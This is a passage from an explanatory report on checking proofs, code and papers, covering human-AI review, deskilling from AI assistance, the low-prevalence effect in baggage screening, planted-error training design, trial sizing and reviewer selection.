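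They also found mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's famous proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version requires five and so proves slightly less. This doesn't mean the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate can't rely on the Lean proof to verify it. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare Anthropic's formal proof with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results differed in scope or definition, but none of the differences revealed a mathematical error.

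Comparing formal and informal versions can be slow. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) designed a procedure in which a person would check only that the assumptions and conclusion of a formal proof matched the original theorem. They reported that formalisation, partly done by people, was taking much longer than expected, and told readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet. They also warned that people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified", which would make a mismatch hard to notice.

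No published research seems to test how well people spot such mismatches or whether training helps. Experimental papers have no equivalent of Lean, since no program can confirm from the text alone that a trial was fairly randomised.

### People and AI checking together

If people and AI systems miss different errors, an organisation could benefit from using both. In the 2024 study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, AI critics outperformed human contractors but also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic raised fewer of these false alarms than the critic did alone, but they caught only about as many bugs.

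*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Abel Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which AI help was associated with worse results. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and others gave an AI system minimal guidance while it did the work.

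Teams with and without an AI assistant reproduced the results about equally well, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. But the human-only teams found the most major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led ones. The AI systems dated from 2024, and current ones would probably lead the work much better. It's less clear that better AI would help the assisted teams find as many major errors as the human-only teams, because part of the gap may have come from how people divided their attention. Automatically generated reviews had a similar effect when they steered programmers towards minor issues.

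As with two code inspectors, how much a person adds to an AI system depends on how many of the same errors they both find. Suppose the system finds 70 of 100 errors, and a trained reader working alone would find 30. The reader adds nothing if the system also finds all 30, and about nine errors if the two sets are unrelated. If the reader has trained on exactly the kinds of error the system misses, the gain could be 30. The benchmarks give a rough idea of what those kinds are, such as misrepresented citations in astrophysics, but they don't include human readers, so they can't measure this gain.

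People may also be needed to judge how much an error matters. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the human judges considered 86 potentially serious. The AI checker had called only 62 of those serious, so someone who relied on its ratings would have missed 24. But severity is partly a matter of opinion, and two human judges might also have disagreed.

Finally, organisations need to know how good their AI checker is. They can plant errors and measure how many it finds, but somebody has to decide whether its other objections are right. If another AI system decides, that system needs checking too. A few skilled readers could do this by examining a sample of the results, so this need doesn't justify training everyone.

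### Does using AI wear the skill away?

People who rely on AI checkers may become worse at checking alone. The most worrying evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI.

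The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. That is a relative fall of about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Spotting a growth on a screen is also more like proofreading than like following an argument.

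*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment closer to auditing. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. This is a concern if these engineers are expected to review AI-written code, because debugging is the part of the quiz closest to that job.

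*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a randomised study with logic puzzles, gives much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People's scores rose by 1.95 points without AI help, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The engineers were learning something new, so the experiment showed that AI can interfere with acquiring a skill, not that it weakens a skill people already have. Only the study of doctors involved people already experienced at the task, and it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Slower learning would still matter, because an organisation that wants experienced reviewers in ten years has to train novices now.

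People's own accounts of learning with AI are mixed. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, most participants said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, many of whom described learning new skills with AI or taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Both can be true, since someone can learn to do more kinds of work while understanding each one less well. Neither study tested what people could do without AI.

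Another reply is that the effect depends on how people use the tool. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who left the coding or debugging to the AI scored lowest, while those who stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking it to explain concepts, did far better. However, these groups were small, and the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. An auditor who left the work to the AI would read only its list of objections, while one who stayed engaged might read the proof, code or paper first.

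## How should training with planted errors be designed and tested?

Many airports already plant targets in screeners' ordinary work by using threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. Real bombs and guns are so rare in cabin baggage that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that the system adds weapons to between 1% and 4% of bag images.

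A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was a fake image it had planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also see a message when they miss a planted weapon, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take extra training.

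There is little public evidence that the system improves detection, partly because performance data are classified. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system relative to those that had not, though the airports may have differed in other ways. There is better evidence that the scores measure a real skill. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to catch people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items.

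Screeners also train on computers away from the checkpoint. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) cites several studies that found such training necessary to reach and maintain high detection. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger report that one programme, X-Ray Tutor, reduced false alarms because screeners learned to tell weapons from harmless objects that look similar. This is an improvement in skill, which the *BMJ* trial could not demonstrate. But the skill may be narrow. In a laboratory experiment, people who practised finding knives over five sessions became better at recognising them but did worse when unfamiliar knives appeared.

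### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss rare targets far more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate in a simulated screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in the criterion), but there was no consistent effect on their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′). Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the average shift is probably an overestimate. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage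 over novices.

Even a modest shift of this kind can make a reader miss many more flaws. A reader might find 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. If the same reader became cautious enough to flag only 3% of sound items, they would find only about 36% of flaws, with no loss of skill.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, but only interrupting the search with bursts of practice worked (Peltier and Becker, 2017, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). People searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. This search was interrupted by ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half with a weapon, on which people got feedback. They then missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than they did when weapons were common, but they raised more false alarms, so d′ barely changed.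 Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of cytologists (who examine cells for cancer), found that bursts raised d′ as well. Chen and Howe warn that the effect wears off within a few dozen items.

Becker and colleagues mixed the practice into the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-shaped figures, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 planted Ts with feedback to 250 ordinary displays helped the students find more of the Ts that had not been planted, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

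In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, the students found more targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had met most often. Similarly, a company that plants only loops that run one step too far may train reviewers to find those errors without making them any better at finding a missing password check.

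### Does the effect apply to proofs, code and papers?

An auditor's task resembles a screener's because a page of proof, like a screening image, stays in view until the expert moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) contrasts screening images with the signals used in older vigilance research, which quickly disappeared. The effect has also appeared outside baggage screening. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found in 2018 that people handling email were worse at detecting attacks when 1% of messages were malicious than when 20% were. Like auditing, that task involves reading, although a suspicious email is much easier to recognise than a false lemma.

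Planted errors may help referees less than planted targets help screeners. Screeners make hundreds of quick decisions, nearly all with the same response, while a referee may spend a week on one proof and must give reasons for the verdict. Screeners also usually recognize a gun when they look at it. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planted targets reduced the misses in which people never looked at the target, from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target. They did not reliably reduce the misses in which people looked straight at the target and failed to identify it, which is the kind of mistake a referee makes by reading a false line of a proof and accepting it.

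No published experiment seems to have varied the share of proofs or code changes that were faulty and measured how many errors people caught. Until one does, it's reasonable to expect that auditors will be more willing to approve items when errors are rare, and that planted errors will help more with this tendency than with a lack of understanding.

### Which errors to plant

The psychologist Anders Ericsson defined "deliberate practice" as practice that a teacher designs to improve a particular weakness, with feedback and chances to try again. Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer reported in 1993 that the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for thousands of hours more than weaker ones. But in 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies and found that the amount of practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games,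 21% in music, 4% in education and under 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted ordinary experience as deliberate practice. If he is right, the low figure for professions is a reason to design practice carefully instead of assuming that reviewers improve by reviewing. These studies are correlational, and none tested practice at auditing.

Planted errors suit this kind of practice because the teacher knows where they are and can choose them to fit the learner's weakness. But they can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated the realism of 600 images with planted weapons. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse or seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners who practice on such images could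 learn to spot these flaws instead of the weapons.

Readers can spot a planted mistake in a proof in a similar way. If someone changes a plus sign to a minus in line 8 and leaves line 9 alone, a reader can find the error by noticing that the lines don't match, without understanding either one. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually carries the mistake through the rest of the argument.

Naturally occurring errors avoid this problem, but somebody has to find them first. Ericsson suggested that radiologists practise on libraries of old mammograms for which doctors already know the outcome. A similar library for proofs could use the errors that First Proof's referees found, or papers whose authors later announced a mistake. Such collections are small and become outdated quickly, so a sensible compromise is to practise mostly on planted errors and keep the natural ones for the test. Airports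 similarly use real weapons to check whether screeners' scores on fake ones reflect their ability to detect real ones.

### Feedback and sound items

Deliberate practice depends on prompt feedback, but feedback on ordinary work can worsen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in studies that gave feedback after every item than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect a target.

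This favours giving feedback on practice items, where errors are common. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but only with the most common kind of target. With feedback, they seemed to help with the less common kind too. Feedback on technical work should also explain which line is wrong and why, since a reader told only that they missed something in a 20-line proof may still not see it.

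Practice sets also need items without errors. In a 2012 trial, Martin Pusic and colleagues gave 100 trainee doctors sets of ankle X-rays to practise on, in which 30%, 50% or 70% showed an injury. On the same final test, those who had practised on the 70% set found more of the injuries but also judged more healthy ankles to be injured, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A course in which every proof is faulty would probably also make trainees readier to judge a proof faulty, whether or not it is, and they would need practice with a more realistic mix before starting work.

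Studying sound work may itself help trainees find errors. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021) describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item and could then search bags effectively. An auditor might similarly learn which omissions are normal in a field. Sound items are also needed to measure false alarms. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) notes that many systems record only hits on planted weapons, and that they could measure false alarms by also inserting images of whole bags known to be harmless.

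### Difficulty, spacing and delayed tests

Research on erroneous examples, which are worked solutions that contain a mistake, suggests that beginners need more help than experts. In 2007 Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl gave students a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. The mixture helped students who knew the subject well to solve unfamiliar problems afterwards, but those who knew little learned more from correct solutions alone. Marking the errors helped the weaker students. A course for beginners could therefore start by showing them where each error is and asking why it is wrong, and only later ask them to find errors themselves.

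Test items should be hard enough that people miss some. Buser and colleagues found that when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. As the hit rate rose over the years, the number of images needed for that reliability grew from 92 to 205. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly so that screeners don't learn to recognize them.

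Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. By the same formula, that would take about 170 images, which a screener sees in a few months. A company could collect as many results on short functions, but no referee will read 170 papers for a test. A handful of planted errors can show whether a trained group does better on average, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

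Spreading practice out seems to help complex skills last. In 2006 Carol-Anne Moulton and colleagues taught 38 junior surgeons to join tiny blood vessels in four sessions, held either on one day or a week apart. A month later, the surgeons with weekly sessions performed better on most measures. Surgery is a manual skill, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that four two-hour sessions would probably work better than the *BMJ*'s single day.

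A trial should also test people both straight after training and a week later, because benefits can appear late or fade. In 2014 Deanne Adams, Bruce McLaren and colleagues compared pupils who found and corrected errors in decimal problems with pupils who solved the problems themselves. The groups scored about the same straight afterwards, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors were clearly ahead.

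### Planted errors in live work

Airports can plant fake weapons safely because the fake exists only on the screen and disappears when the screener responds. A bug planted in code becomes a real bug if nobody removes it. It can also distract a reviewer from a genuine error nearby, so the work needs to be read again after the planted error is removed, just as the screener examines the bag again.

In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, several changes with hidden security flaws to see whether the maintainers would notice them. The researchers said they kept all the flawed changes out of the code, but the experiment still took up volunteers' time and damaged their trust. The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and in 2021 they banned contributions from the university and rechecked hundreds of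 its earlier ones.

An employer could avoid most of this by telling reviewers in advance that some items will contain planted errors, as airports do. It could also plant errors only in copies that the release system cannot publish, keep a record of each error, and reveal it as soon as the reviewer decides. For a proof or paper, it is simpler to keep practice items out of live work entirely, but reviewers then know when they are being tested and may read more carefully than usual.

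### How many reviewers a trial needs

Figures from the *BMJ* trial give an idea of the size required. Cochrane's estimate of the gain from training was 0.55 errors out of nine, and Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, gives the standard deviation of reviewers' scores as 1.8 to 1.9. Dividing 0.55 by 1.9 gives an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

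n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.29² ≈ 190

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If nearly a third of the reviewers dropped out, as in the *BMJ* trial, researchers would have to recruit about 275 per group to end up with 190.

The *BMJ* trial was smaller than this. If its 418 remaining reviewers were split evenly among three groups, each group had about 140. A comparison of one trained group with the untrained group then had roughly a two in three chance of detecting an effect of this size, and a lower chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

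Testing each person on several papers would reduce the number of people needed, because scores depend partly on which errors a paper contains.

### One trained reader or two untrained ones?

In Cochrane's comparison, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.7 of the nine errors, or 30%, and trained reviewers found 36%. If two untrained reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss an error 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so together they would find 51%. Adding a second untrained reviewer would then raise the share of errors found by 21 percentage points, more than three times the 6-point gain from training.

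The misses won't be independent, because some errors are hard for everybody and reviewers with the same education will share gaps in knowledge. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of the three easiest errors and a 10% chance of finding each of the other six. Each reviewer still finds 30% on average, but a pair finds only 43%. The second reader would still match the training by finding 9% of the errors the first one missed.

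A second reader also adds false alarms, which the *BMJ* trial did not measure. The table assumes that every reviewer, trained or not, wrongly objects to 10% of a paper's sound features, and that reviewers' hits and false alarms are independent.

| Who reads the paper | Errors found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained reviewer | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| One trained reviewer | 36% | 10% | 0.93 |
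| Two untrained reviewers | 51% | 19% | 0.90 |
| Two trained reviewers | 59% | 19% | 1.11 |

Measured by d′, training and adding a second reader are about equally effective, since much of the second reader's contribution is simply more objections. If training also raises false alarms, adding a second reader is better. Training takes less time overall when people review often, because a day's course takes about as long as a second reader would spend on three papers at three hours each, and the second reader's time is needed again for every paper.

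Experiments on people searching in pairs have had mixed results. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe and colleagues' work, one searcher tended to miss the same targets as the other. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) cites research by Kunar and others in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets in simulated mammograms. It also cites an experiment by Menneer and others in which people missed fewer targets when each searched for a different kind of target. This result supports giving code reviewers different roles.

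Chen and Howe compared using a second reader with using planted targets. In one arrangement, two people searched every image. In the other, only one person searched each image, and the second searches were replaced by searches of images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and d′ was about the same in the two arrangements. People also took longer to declare an image clear when there were planted targets (22.8 seconds, compared with 13.5, in the first experiment). Each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers and could have missed a moderate difference in d′, but Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

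### Choosing good checkers

Organisations could also pick people who are already good at finding errors. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that their scores on a search with common targets correlated at 0.67 with their scores when targets were rare. Tests of memory and attention correlated with the rare-target scores at only about 0.3. A short version of the job is apparently the best predictor of how well someone will do it, and it can contain plenty of targets even if the job itself has few.

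Hardmeier and colleagues compared 101 airport screeners hired partly on a test of recognising guns and knives in cluttered X-rays with 453 hired without it. The first group was better at detecting prohibited items after about a year in the job than the others were after an average of almost ten years. The first group was also younger, with an average age of 35 compared with 49. The difference in detection remained after adjustment for age and experience, but screeners were not randomly assigned to the groups.

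The *BMJ* figures allow a rough comparison between selecting reviewers and training them. The better half of any group scores about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's average, or 1.5 errors in this case. If a journal kept the half of its reviewers who did better on some test, the average number of errors they found would rise by 1.5 times the test's correlation with later performance. The correlation would have to be about 0.36 to match the gain of 0.55 errors from training. The airport test had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on planted weapons at work, but nobody knows whether a test for reviewers could do as well, and a score from one paper with nine errors may be too unreliable.

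Selecting people who are already good at finding errors works only when there are more candidates than places. A company with 20 applicants for five posts can give them all a faulty program and hire the ones who find the fault, but an editor who has to write to ten people to get two reviews has too few willing reviewers to turn half of them away.
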